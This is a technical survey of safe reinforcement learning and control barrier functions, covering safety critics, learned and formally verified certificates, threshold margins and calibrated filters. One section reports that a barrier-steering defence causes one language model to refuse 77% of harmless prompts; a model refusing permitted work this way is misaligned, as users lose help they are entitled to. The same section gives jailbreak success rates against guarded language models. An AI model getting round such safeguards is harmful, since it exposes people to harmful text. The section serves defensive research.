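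In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Yu and colleagues used such a critic to train a policy. They replaced the budget with a limit on the learned worst score at each state. They proved only that the method converges to a local optimum, assuming the critic learns much faster than the policy.

### Three regions from one reward

Sue and colleagues change the reward instead, so that discounting cannot hide a later failure. They train a value function that should be positive on safe states and negative on irrecoverable and unsafe ones.

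A safe step earns a reward between 0 and 1, which grows with the distance from the unsafe region. Entering that region at step t costs

1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)).

This penalty grows with t exactly as fast as discounting shrinks it. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the system fails after 20 steps. Discounted to the start, the earlier rewards add up to at most 8.8. A fixed penalty of 10 would shrink to 1.2, so the total could be positive and the starting state could look safe. The growing penalty is about 82 at step 20 and 10 after discounting, which makes the total negative.

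The safety filter allows a proposed action if its learned value is above a threshold ε₂. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest value. With an exact value function and ε₂ = 0, the filter keeps the system in the safe region, because every safe state has at least one action with a positive value.

Training episodes have a maximum length, so the value function cannot account for failures that would occur after an episode ends. The penalty can also become very large, which may make it hard for a neural network to fit. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a failure at step 1,000 is about 2.3 million.

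Sue and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at a fixed 1.2 m/s and can only steer. The car had to reach a corner of a square area without entering a forbidden disc in the middle. They trained each method with ten seeds and evaluated it over 100 episodes. The table gives the average return and the share of episodes without a violation:

| Method | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
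| no constraint | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| RSPO, a risk-sensitive method | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| safety filter | 7.1 | 100% |
| Lagrangian relaxation, which uses a multiplier | 2.8 | 100% |
| penalty for violations | −2.1 | 100% |

The filter earned more reward than the other two methods that had no violations. Its lead over Lagrangian relaxation is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the filter used ε₂ = 67.38, chosen by a search over settings, instead of the theoretical value of zero. This threshold is a discounted sum of rewards, not a probability or a distance, so its meaning changes with γ and with the shape of the reward.

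The same filter also worked with four policies from other training methods. Three of them, including one that acted at random, stayed safe in every episode, and the fourth stayed safe in 98.8% of episodes. Sue and colleagues attribute the failures to the filter's own safety policy, which draws its actions at random from a learned distribution.

They also tried it on a soft silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats its wires. The limb had to stay within 30° of vertical, but the simulator used for training had a typical error of about 15°. With ε₂ = 90, the filter kept the real limb within the limit during the recorded runs of a sequence that would otherwise have taken it outside. The proof does not apply to this result, because the value function came from an inaccurate simulator.

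### Barrier functions of state and action

With an accurate model, a designer can compute the worst future score for sample states directly, without the discounted update. *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train a function that scores actions as well as states.

Reinforcement learning methods start with a small set already shown to be controlled invariant. For each sample state, they calculate the worst score over the next k steps under the best actions, requiring the system to end in the small set. This gives a function B, whose sign is opposite to that of h, that is at most zero on a larger safe set. Increasing k never shrinks this larger set.

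The barrier condition for an action u in state x is B(f(x, u)) ≤ 0. In discrete time, the left side can depend on u in a complicated way, so a filter may be slow or may miss the best permitted action. He and colleagues therefore train a separate function

Q(x, u) = q₁(x) + q₂(x)u + uᵀQ₃(x)u

to approximate B(f(x, u)). Neural networks supply q₁, q₂ and Q₃, and the design makes Q convex in u. The filter then has to solve only a simple convex problem, however complicated the networks are. The restricted form can also make the approximation less accurate.

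The guarantee allows for a limited error in the learned Q. Suppose this error is never more than Δ, and from every safe state some action brings B down to −λ or lower. The filter accepts actions with a learned value of at most −λ + Δ. That action always passes, since the error can raise its value by at most Δ. Any action that passes has a true value of at most −λ + 2Δ, so the system stays in the safe set if Δ ≤ λ/2.

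He and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls. Its angle had to stay within 0.15 rad and its speed within 1 rad/s. They set λ to 0.05 in the version with this guarantee, so the error could be at most 0.025. For training data, they started with a grid of 64,000 state-action combinations and kept between 37,027 and 42,109 of them, depending on the version.

They then ran the filters with three existing controllers from 551 starting states near the edge of the safe set. The filters made the controllers considerably safer and raised the task cost by at most about 34%. In the plotted runs with the error margin, almost all trajectories stayed in the safe set. Some left it, so at least one assumption of the theorem must have failed in practice. He and colleagues point to the solver, which sometimes returned poor solutions when Q did not have the simple quadratic form.

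The method needs a model to produce the training data, but the finished filter doesn't use one, because Q already contains the effect of the action. He et al. suggest that Q-learning could remove the need for a model in training too. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) takes this approach.

### Barrier conditions during training

A filter corrects a policy after training. Zhao and colleagues instead include the barrier condition in the training itself, so that the policy learns to satisfy it without a filter. For a barrier function h with a condition on one step ahead, each update adds up the violations of

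h(x′) − h(x) ≥ −κ₁(h(x))

over a batch of states, where κ₁ limits how fast the reserve may fall. The policy pays a penalty for the sum of the violations and a further penalty for its square. The multiplier rises in proportion to the sum, with a factor that grows during training, so the designer no longer has to tune a separate step size for it. The method learns a model of the system from data to predict x′.

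When no barrier function is available, the method learns one. It assigns a signal of zero to permitted states and a negative number D to violating states. Let H(x) be the expected discounted total of these signals from state x under the current policy. H is zero exactly where the policy never causes a violation and negative everywhere else. The next policy must satisfy H(x′) ≥ (1 − ε)H(x), where x′ is the state that follows x, so from a state where H is zero it can move only to other states where H is zero. The new policy therefore keeps the old safe set, and it can add states from which one action leads into that set.

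Zhao and colleagues prove that the safe set grows towards the largest one if H is exact and each update finds the best solution among all policies. They acknowledge that practical training searches only near the current policy and usually finds a smaller set. The threshold at zero leaves little room for error. In one of their drone tasks, D is −0.1. If γ is 0.99, a single violation 100 steps ahead makes H equal to −0.037, so an error of 0.04 in the network could raise the estimate above zero and make the state look safe.

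A second difficulty is that when the policy must also approach a goal, the goal and barrier conditions can conflict, leaving the robot stuck in front of an obstacle. For tasks with a given barrier function, Zhao and colleagues train a backup policy without the goal condition. The backup policy takes over when the robot has been stuck for some time and runs until the robot has moved away or a time limit has passed.

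Kushwaha and Biron list this conflict among the main open problems for methods that combine Lyapunov and barrier conditions, particularly when the model is uncertain. They find that these combined methods have become the most active part of the field since 2022. They also find that research on certificates in reinforcement learning has moved since 2017 towards methods that need no model. Systems with many variables, or with variables the controller cannot observe, remain difficult for all these methods.

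### Policies that should be safe whatever they choose

Another approach limits the learning algorithm to choices that all keep the system in the same safe set, so it can use any of them, including random ones, without a filter or a penalty. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. At each decision, the learning algorithm picks one controller from a finite table instead of setting the thrust directly. Each controller in the table is stable on its own.

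They tested four ways of choosing, with 40 simulated flights of 10 seconds for each:

| Choice of controller | Average reward | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| learned policy | −1,873 | 27 |
| learned policy, 10% random choices | −1,914 | 206 |
| learned policy, 30% random choices | −2,143 | 515 |
| entirely random | −2,353 | 987 |

None of the 160 flights broke a safety limit. The drone's largest pitch angle was almost the same for all four, between 0.314 and 0.328 rad. Learning improved performance, but safety seemed to depend on the table of controllers.

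The proof doesn't fully support this conclusion. For each controller, Tsai and colleagues find a Lyapunov function whose sublevel set is forward invariant, which means a system that starts in the set stays there under that controller. But the function and its set can differ between controllers, so switching controllers may take the system out of the set it started in.

A two-variable example shows how this can happen. Controller A moves the state anticlockwise along ellipses on which 4x₁² + x₂² is constant, and controller B moves it anticlockwise along ellipses on which x₁² + 4x₂² is constant. Both have slight damping, so either one alone brings the state to rest. Starting from (2, 0), A takes the state almost to (0, 4). If B then takes over, the state moves to nearly (−8, 0). Repeating this switching drives the state further away each time.

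A single Lyapunov function that decreases under every controller would close the gap. Keeping each controller active for long enough before switching can also help. Tsai and colleagues include a minimum holding time to avoid excessive switching, but they don't specify in their theorem how long it must be.

The random flights are weaker evidence than they appear. A flight has 1,000 time steps, so one with 987 switches changes controller at almost every step. In the two-variable example, switching that rapidly behaves much like the average of A and B, which moves the state in a slowly shrinking circle. The dangerous pattern switches only once every quarter turn, and random choices at every step would almost never produce it.

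## Can the boundary be learned from examples and then trusted?

Safety critics learn from the outcomes of many runs. Sometimes an engineer has only a model of the machine and example states labelled safe or unsafe. The engineer can fit a barrier function, usually a neural network, to these examples, but then has to show that it also works at the states between them.

### Fitting a barrier function to samples

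Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, train h by minimising a sum of three penalties:

λ_s Σ [γ_safe − h]₊ over safe samples
+ λ_u Σ [h + γ_unsafe]₊ over unsafe samples
+ λ_d Σ [γ_dyn − (ḣ + α(h))]₊ over samples with a known action.

Here [z]₊ is z if z is positive and zero otherwise, the γs are small margins, and the λs are weights. The first two penalties make h positive on safe samples and negative on unsafe ones. The third enforces the barrier condition, which limits how fast h may fall. A further term keeps the network's parameters small.

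Without the third penalty, h would only be a classifier. Suppose a designer labels the car's state safe whenever the car is at least 5 m from the wall. Then h = D − 5 fits the labels perfectly but ignores speed. At 6 m and 20 m/s, the car cannot stop before the wall, so no valid barrier function can be positive there, even though the state is labelled safe. Training can only compromise between the label and the barrier condition.

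In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) add the penalties in stages. They first train the network to separate safe from unsafe samples, then gradually increase the weight of the barrier condition.

### Learning from safe demonstrations alone

Few people want to crash real cars to collect unsafe samples. Robey and colleagues need only safe demonstrations and a known equation of motion:

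1. Record states and actions while an expert operates the machine safely.
2. Draw a ball of radius ε around each recorded state. Together the balls form a region 𝒟, which must lie inside the stated constraint.
3. Surround 𝒟 with a thin band, sample states from it, and treat them all as unsafe.
4. Fit h so that it is at least γ_safe on recorded states well inside 𝒟, at most −γ_unsafe on the band samples, and satisfies the barrier condition with γ_dyn to spare at every recorded state under the expert's own action.

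The edge of the data becomes the edge of the safe set. The band can be thin because a continuous-time trajectory cannot jump over it.

If the samples are dense enough, the set h ≥ 0 lies inside 𝒟, contains the balls around the inner samples, and satisfies the barrier condition throughout. The expert's actions prove that a suitable action exists. Near the band, where h is negative, the condition requires h to rise, so the expert must be moving back towards the middle of the data. Recordings of ordinary driving may contain few such recoveries.

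Robey and colleagues first tested the method on a system with two variables,

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + (x₁² + 1)u₁ and ẋ₂ = −x₂ + (x₂² + 1)u₂,

where both variables must stay at or below 1. The demonstrations filled a ring around the origin, from a radius of about 0.13 to 0.47, and included short runs from both edges towards the middle. The band samples lay on circles of radius 0.1 and 0.5. The learned safe set was a narrower ring, from about 0.23 to 0.40.

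They checked the theorem's conditions at every sample, and all held. But they took the slope of h from its gradient at the sample itself, while the theorem requires the steepest slope anywhere in the surrounding ball, so the check is slightly weaker than a proof. In the plotted runs, trajectories that started outside the ring also moved into it, even from well outside 𝒟, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

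### When the band covers safe states

In this example, every state that the band excludes is safe. With both controls at zero, each variable shrinks towards zero, so the whole permitted region is already forward invariant. The learned set leaves out the centre of the ring, about a third of the disc of radius 0.4, including the origin, where the system could stay indefinitely. A filter based on this h has to keep pushing the system away from the origin.

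A boundary learned from a cautious driver who never comes within 20 m of the wall would likewise reflect the driver's habits rather than the car's braking ability. It would exclude a car parked 10 m from the wall.

Robey and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If every route from an enclosed region to a violation passes through the learned set, the designer can leave out the band on the side facing that region. A state at the centre of the ring can reach danger only by crossing the ring, where the filter takes over.

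The condition is harder to meet for machines with inertia, because it applies to full states, including speed. Suppose the demonstrations cover only distances up to 60 m from the wall. A car 100 m away at 20 m/s could accelerate at 5 m/s² and reach 60 m at about 28 m/s, when it would need 85 m to stop safely, so it would bypass the learned set.

Robey and colleagues used the remedy in a second experiment, with two simulated aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. The state had six variables, and h was a network with two layers of 64 neurons. One set of demonstrations came from a controller with a known barrier function, and the other came from people steering both aircraft in a browser. The aircraft avoided each other in all the plotted tests, including those with starts from which the original controller would have made them collide. But they did not report checking the theorem's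 conditions for this network, so its safety remains unproven.

### From samples to the states between them

The proof requires a limit on how fast h can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. Suppose h has Lipschitz constant 5 and every state in a region lies within 0.02 of a safe sample. Then h at any state in the region differs from h at the nearest safe sample by at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. If h is at least 0.1 at every safe sample, it cannot be negative anywhere in the region.

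The same argument works for the band and the barrier condition, each with its own constant. The safe and unsafe samples must also be far enough apart for the function to change sign between them. With margins of 0.1 on the safe side and 0.3 on the unsafe side, a function with L = 5 requires a distance of at least 0.08 between the two groups.

The number of samples grows quickly with the number of variables. If distance means the largest difference in any one variable, each sample covers a cube of side 0.04, so a unit cube needs 25 samples along each side:

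| Variables | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 625 |
| 4 | 390,625 |
| 6 | 244 million |
| 10 | about 10¹⁴ |

Halving the margin halves the permitted radius, which multiplies the number of samples needed by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten. Robey and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth with dimension but point out that demonstrations concentrate on the states that matter for the task.

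The constant L is also hard to find. Computing it exactly for a neural network is intractable in general. Multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices gives an upper bound, but usually a loose one. If the bound is ten times too large, the samples must be ten times closer together, and a system with six variables needs a million times as many samples.

Errors in the model or the sensors raise the requirements further. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) assume known bounds on both kinds of error and again give conditions on the density of the data. They tested their version in a driving simulator, with camera images as input.

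### Systems where one corner settles a whole cell

Some systems are much easier to check. In a monotone system, raising any state variable or input never lowers a later state variable. The car facing the wall is monotone if its state consists of its closeness to the wall and its speed. Under the same braking, a car that starts closer and faster also ends up closer and faster.

For such a system, a designer can check a whole box of states by testing only its worst corner. If braking prevents a collision from 30 m away at 15 m/s, it also prevents one when the car is farther away and approaching more slowly, so the designer doesn't need to sample those states.

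In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) prove that a monotone system is safe exactly when a monotone barrier function exists, provided that increasing an unsafe state always leaves it unsafe. They train a neural network that is monotone by design and use a simulator to check it at selected corners of boxes in the state space. Under mild assumptions about the boxes, the number of simulator queries grows in proportion to the number of variables. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables and a traffic network with 1,000.

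The method may fail to find a barrier function even when one exists, and many machines are not monotone. A car that can steer around an obstacle is not, because steering further left may help in one position and cause a crash in another. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But the larger system generally gives only upper and lower bounds on the original's behaviour, so a safe system may still fail the test.

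### Verifying a finished network

Formal verification checks a trained network over entire regions instead of at samples. Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. On each simplex they calculate linear upper and lower bounds for h, its gradient and the equation of motion. There are then three possibilities:

- the bounds prove that the conditions hold, and the simplex is finished;
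- the bounds prove a violation, and h is not a valid barrier function;
- the bounds are too loose to decide, and the program cuts the simplex along its longest edge and tries again.

The simplices stay large where the conditions hold by a wide margin and become small where h or the barrier condition is close to zero. A uniform covering would need the small spacing everywhere.

Vertovec and colleagues verified six networks, for systems with two to four state variables. They compared their method with dReal, a solver that works on the exact nonlinear formulas:

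| Neurons per hidden layer | Time | Regions examined | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

Running on a modest graphics card, the method was more than 300 times faster than dReal in both cases that dReal finished. The first and last networks have the same hidden layers, but the last took about 1,300 times as long as the first. The difficulty depends heavily on the system, and these results provide little evidence about systems with ten variables.

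Verification also does not show that the safe set is useful. A function that is negative everywhere passes verification because its safe set is empty. Like the braking test, the proof depends on an accurate model.

*Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) builds the guarantee into training instead. The method divides the states into cells and calculates where families of controllers could take the system from each cell. If every family might lead to an obstacle, the cell counts as unsafe. Training then chooses only among the families shown to avoid obstacles. The labels come from the model and apply to whole cells, so the designer does not have to generalise from samples.

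### Barrier conditions for language models

Since 2024, researchers have also applied barrier conditions to language models. A language model writes text one piece, or token, at a time. For each token, its layers compute long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers treat the hidden state as the system's state and a change to it as the action. A learned score of harmfulness replaces the car's danger score.

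Earlier methods scored the text with a classifier and solved an optimisation problem during generation, which can slow the model down. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, instead train small networks to score hidden states directly. They label each response safe or unsafe and give every token in it the same label. The harmless opening words of a harmful answer therefore count as unsafe, so the score can give some warning before any harmful text appears.

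Let z_t be the hidden state at token t, in one chosen layer. When the barrier condition fails, the method finds the step u closest to the model's own step z_t − z_{t−1} that satisfies

∇h(z_t) · u ≥ −αh(z_t),

and replaces z_t with z_{t−1} + u. A formula gives u directly, so each correction takes about 2.4 ms. The closest earlier method takes at least 140 ms.

Their training penalises wrong signs of h but not violations of the barrier condition. The omission hardly matters in their model of the dynamics, because the action sets the hidden state's velocity without limit, so some action satisfies the condition wherever the gradient of h is not zero. Kim's objection to simulated robots that can stop instantly applies here too.

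The language model actually computes the next hidden state from the next token, and the proof doesn't show that this state will stay in the safe set. Tran and colleagues claim only local invariance, over one step and under their approximate dynamics. They correct the state again at the next token if necessary. Recovery is also slow in theory. At their usual setting of α = 0.01, a violation shrinks by 1% per token, so halving it takes about 69 tokens.

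Unlike a car, a language model can stop at any token. Ending the response keeps the text safe unless it is already harmful, so irrecoverable states are less of a concern than the accuracy of the score.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how often attacks produced harmful text, without and with the method. The standard attacks were the same nine types used in training, but aimed at new harmful behaviours. The adaptive attacks targeted the defended model itself and were not part of training.

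| Model | Standard attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |

The defence works well against familiar attacks but is much less reliable against new ones. On Gemma, the success rate of adaptive attacks had a standard deviation of 23 points across training runs. When an attack succeeds, either the hidden state left the safe set or the score was wrong about the text, and these figures do not show which.

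Larger values of α strengthened the defence but made the model less useful. On Qwen2, α = 1 cut the success rate of adaptive attacks to about 3%, but the model refused 77% of harmless test prompts, up from 28% without the method. Even at α = 0.01, its score on a school mathematics test fell from 25% to 13%, although its score on a general knowledge test was unaffected. The other three models lost little on either test.

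Tran and colleagues trained a barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm and combined them into a smooth function that never exceeds the smallest of the 14, so all 14 barriers are non-negative whenever the function is. On Qwen2, the combined function reduced harmful responses from 22.8% to 0.9%, compared with an average of 4.7% for a single barrier. When the barriers were linear scores instead of neural networks, the combined function reduced harmful responses to 2.9%.

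Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier*, prove that a level set of the score is invariant, but only for an idealised model. They treat the depth of the network as continuous time, so a trajectory runs through the layers while the number of tokens stays fixed. The controller changes the first token, and a smooth toxicity score applies to the last one. The model does not include choosing and adding the next token.

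The first token affects the score only through its second derivative, much as braking affects the car's distance from the wall. The proof also assumes that the correction has no size limit, that the trajectory stays where the first token can still influence the score, and that the starting state is not approaching the threshold too fast. Under these conditions, h never falls below the lower of its starting value and a chosen target.

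Singh and colleagues simulated a transformer with two tokens, each moving on a circle. The threshold on toxicity was 0.5, and h was supposed to stay at or above 0.1. In 150 runs h never became negative, but it fell below 0.1 in 1.3% of them. This may have happened because the simulation corrected the state in steps, while the proof requires continuous correction. They have not yet applied the filter to a pretrained model.

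## How much margin should the thresholds leave?

Most of the guarantees so far assume an exact model, immediate reactions and accurate measurements. Real machines don't fully meet these assumptions, so a designer sets the threshold some distance inside the true limit. The designer can choose that distance by adding together allowances for disturbances, delay and estimation error.

### Disturbances with a known limit

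Let a single number follow

s_{t+1} = 0.5s_t + w_t, with |w_t| ≤ 1.

If |s| is at most 2, its next value is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so the interval |s| ≤ 2 is forward invariant. No smaller closed interval is forward invariant, because a constant push of 1 brings the state arbitrarily close to 2. A system that starts in this interval |s| ≤ 2 therefore never crosses a threshold of 3.

If we replace the factor 0.5 with any a between 0 and 1, and disturbances have size at most δ, the smallest invariant interval is |s| ≤ δ/(1 − a). A system that corrects itself slowly (a close to 1) therefore needs a much larger allowance. For a = 0.99 and δ = 1, the interval is |s| ≤ 100.

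A controller that plans ahead can use a smaller allowance for the near future. In the example with a = 0.5, the true state differs from the forecast by at most 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three. To keep the true state within 3, the controller must keep its forecast within 2, then 1.5, then 1.25, and eventually within 1. Control engineers call this constraint tightening.

### Errors in the barrier condition

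Barrier functions have a similar formula. Suppose a filter enforces ḣ ≥ −γh, but a disturbance lets h fall faster by up to δ, so that the system satisfies only

ḣ ≥ −γh − δ.

At h = −δ/γ the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall any further. The set h ≥ −δ/γ is therefore forward invariant, although h ≥ 0 may not be. In *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, Kolathaya and Ames (2018) define input-to-state safety as the system staying in a slightly enlarged set whose size depends on the disturbance.

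For the car, h = D − 5 − v²/10. If the brakes deliver 0.25 m/s² less than the filter commands, then at 20 m/s the reserve h falls 20 × 0.25/5 = 1 m/s faster. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the enlarged set is h ≥ −2, so the car may stop up to 2 m past the 5 m line. A designer who wants the car to stop before the line can add 2 m to the required distance.

The formula assumes that the brakes can supply the extra deceleration the filter commands. At h = −2 and 20 m/s, the filter commands 5.25 m/s², the car achieves 5 m/s², and h stops falling. If the car can brake at only 4.75 m/s² whatever the command, it stops 2.1 m past the line from 20 m/s. A larger γ would shrink the enlarged set that the formula gives but could not shorten this stop.

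A disturbance can also become stronger as the state moves away. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

ẋ = −x + x²u,

where x should stay at or below 2. With u = 0, it does. But if a constant disturbance adds 1 to u, a state that starts at 2 grows without limit in about 0.7 seconds, so no fixed margin would be enough. They change the controller to u = −x², which pushes back harder as x grows. With a disturbance of size at most 1, x then stays at or below 2.25.

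Thresholds need no margin for some disturbances. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, show that the original set remains invariant if the disturbance is small enough and falls to zero at the set's boundary. If the disturbance is not zero there, the system settles into a larger set, which grows with the disturbance.

### Delay and estimation error

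A digital controller measures the state, acts, and then waits for the next measurement. If h can fall at a rate of at most M and the longest wait is τ, h can drop by up to Mτ before the controller responds. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) guarantees safety only at the sampling times, so its margins do not include an allowance for this drop.

When a car accelerates fully towards the wall, h falls at twice the car's speed, so at 20 m/s it falls at 40 m/s. With ten measurements a second, 0.1 s passes between measurements, so the allowance is 4 m.

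The allowance for estimation error is the largest amount by which the estimated h can exceed the true h. If the car's sensors may be wrong by 0.5 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed, the allowance is 0.5 + (20.5² − 20²)/10, or about 2.5 m. The margins that cover the gaps between samples of a learned barrier function serve the same purpose.

At 20 m/s, the allowances are:

| Source | Formula | Values | Allowance |
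|---|---|---|---|
| disturbance | δ/γ | δ = 1 m/s, γ = 0.5 per second | 2 m |
| delay | Mτ | M = 40 m/s, τ = 0.1 s | 4 m |
| estimation error | largest error in h | 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s | 2.5 m |

The total is 8.5 m, so the car needs 53.5 m instead of 45 m. This is cautious because it assumes that the worst case of each kind happens at once and that the driver accelerates fully between measurements. A barrier filter with γ = 0.5 would prevent that acceleration near the boundary. At h = 4 it lets h fall at no more than 2 m/s, or about 0.2 m in a tenth of a second, which reduces the total to about 4.7 m.

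Designers often use a round number instead. In the CartPole task that Han and colleagues used, the position limit is 4 m and the danger score starts to rise at 3.2 m, which leaves a margin of 0.8 m at any cart speed.

### What a margin costs on a robot

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, measured how much a margin helps when the model is wrong. Their filter chooses joint velocities for a humanoid robot with 33 joints, subject to

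ḣ ≥ −αh + ‖∇h‖²/ε.

Here α has the same role as γ, and the last term provides the margin. For a limit on a single joint angle, the gradient has length 1, so the condition is the same as an ordinary barrier condition with the limit moved inwards by 1/(αε). With α = ε = 10, the margin is 0.01 rad, or about 0.6°. Smaller values of α and ε give a larger margin.

In simulation, the robot's parts were 20% heavier than the controller's model assumed, and its hands had to follow circles that passed through its torso. With an ordinary barrier condition, about half of the collisions in the planned motion still occurred, whatever the value of α. With the margin term and ε = 10, none occurred for α up to 30. At α = 35 and above, the commanded velocities jittered near the boundary and collisions returned. Collisions also increased with ε, as expected, since a larger ε means a smaller margin.

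The drawback is that the hands no longer follow the planned motion near the boundary. Lee and colleagues do not report the size of this deviation for their own filter. They left out all settings with α ≤ 20 for a comparison method that applied the barrier condition to accelerations, because the motion strayed too far from the plan. That method still had about half of the collisions at the remaining settings, so even caution that spoils the task does not guarantee safety.

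### Noise without a limit

Suppose w in the first example is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In the long run, the state then has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − 0.25), or about 1.15, and lies beyond 3 in about 0.9% of steps. Doubling the threshold to 6 reduces this to about one step in five million, but no threshold reduces it to zero. The theorem on the edge set excludes this kind of noise because no ultimate bound holds with certainty.

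A better controller may not make a system safer. Cosner and colleagues consider a system in which the next state is the control plus standard normal noise, and the state must stay between −1 and 1. The best control is always zero, but the state still has about a 32% chance of leaving this range at each step and about a 98% chance of leaving it within ten steps.

A designer can promise a limit on the probability of failure over a stated time. The usual tool is a non-negative function W of the state that is at least 1 at every unsafe state. If W never rises on average from one step to the next, it is called a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value W₀. This is because, if each run is stopped when W first reaches 1, the average of W over all runs is still at most W₀. W is at least 1 in every stopped run and non-negative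 in the others, so the fraction of runs that are stopped cannot exceed W₀.

Under persistent noise, W usually rises a little on average when the state is very safe. Suppose it can rise by at most β per step. Then W + β(T − t), which adds β for each remaining step, does not rise on average, and its starting value is W₀ + βT. The chance of failure within T steps is therefore at most

W₀ + βT.

With W₀ = 0.05, β = 0.001 and T = 200, this gives 25%. After 950 steps the bound reaches 100% and says nothing.

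Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, improve the bound for systems that also pull W back towards zero. If the average next value of W is at most W/a + β, with a > 1 and β ≤ 1 − 1/a, the chance of failure is at most

1 − (1 − W₀)(1 − β)^T.

For the same numbers this gives 22% after 200 steps and 65% after 1,000.

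The choice of W matters more. For the state with normal noise and a threshold of 3, W = (s/3)² has an average next value of W/4 + 1/9, so from s = 0 the bound on the chance of crossing the threshold within ten steps is 69%. With W = (s/3)⁴, the bound is 37%. Both are loose, since adding up the chances of crossing at each of the ten steps shows that the true figure is below 9%. Santoyo and colleagues searched for W among polynomials by computer, and report that higher degrees tend to give tighter bounds but take longer to compute.

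A barrier function h can also supply W. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) starts from M − h, where M is the largest value of h. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) uses the same inequality to design controllers for normally distributed disturbances.

This construction fails if h has no upper limit, as when h is the distance to an obstacle. Cosner and colleagues instead use Freedman's inequality, which requires a limit on how far h can drop below its expected value in one step and a limit on its variance. Suppose h starts at 7, never exceeds 10 and does not fall on average. Each step takes it at most 1 below its expected value, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Three kinds of reasoning then give very different guarantees:

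| Reasoning | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| worst case at every step | certain safety for 7 steps |
| Ville's inequality | at most a 30% chance of failure in 100 steps |
| Freedman's inequality | at most a 1.6% chance of failure in 100 steps |

The worst case can be far more extreme than anything that happens in practice. One of their simulated systems uses the slow factor of 0.99 described above, with noise spread evenly between −1 and 1. Its worst-case interval extends to 100, but its long-run standard deviation is only about 4.1.

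### Calibrating a learned threshold

If h or a safety critic comes from training, nobody may know its largest error. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from examples instead. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, apply it to a filter that gives every proposed action a danger score and refuses those at or above a threshold:

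1. Collect n unsafe actions that played no part in training.
2. Choose δ, the acceptable chance of accepting an unsafe action.
3. Set the threshold to the k-th smallest of the n scores, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.

With n = 99 unsafe examples and a limit of δ = 5%, the threshold is the fifth smallest score. If a new unsafe action comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The filter accepts the action only if its score is among the lowest five, which happens at most 5% of the time. A limit of 1% also needs at least 99 unsafe examples.

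The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) notes that the rate for one fixed set follows a Beta distribution. With 99 examples, about one set in 40 gives a true acceptance rate above 10%. The guarantee applies to each decision separately, so the chance of accepting at least one unsafe action grows over a run in which the controller proposes many. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) covers whole stretches of movement by calibrating on sequences of actions, and limits the chance of accepting a sequence that causes a spill.

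A poor score meets the same limit as a good one, but only by refusing more safe actions. Mootz and colleagues measure this cost for filters that work from a latent, which is a neural network's compressed summary of a camera image. They group similar latents and actions into cells and suppose that the filter makes one decision per cell. In an invented example with three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
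|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 2 |
| C | 100 | 50 |

To accept no unsafe actions, the filter must refuse cells B and C, which contain 40% of the safe actions. Mootz and colleagues prove that no such filter can refuse a smaller share. If the filter may accept 2 of the 52 unsafe actions, it can accept cell B and refuse only 10% of the safe actions.

How many safe actions the filter blocks depends on what information the latent keeps. A latent that left out the car's speed would put a parked car 30 m from the wall in the same cell as one approaching at 20 m/s, and the filter would have to reject both. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs at the same calibrated level in a visual navigation task. A separate network trained only on safety labels blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals, though it still can't recover information missing from the camera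 images.

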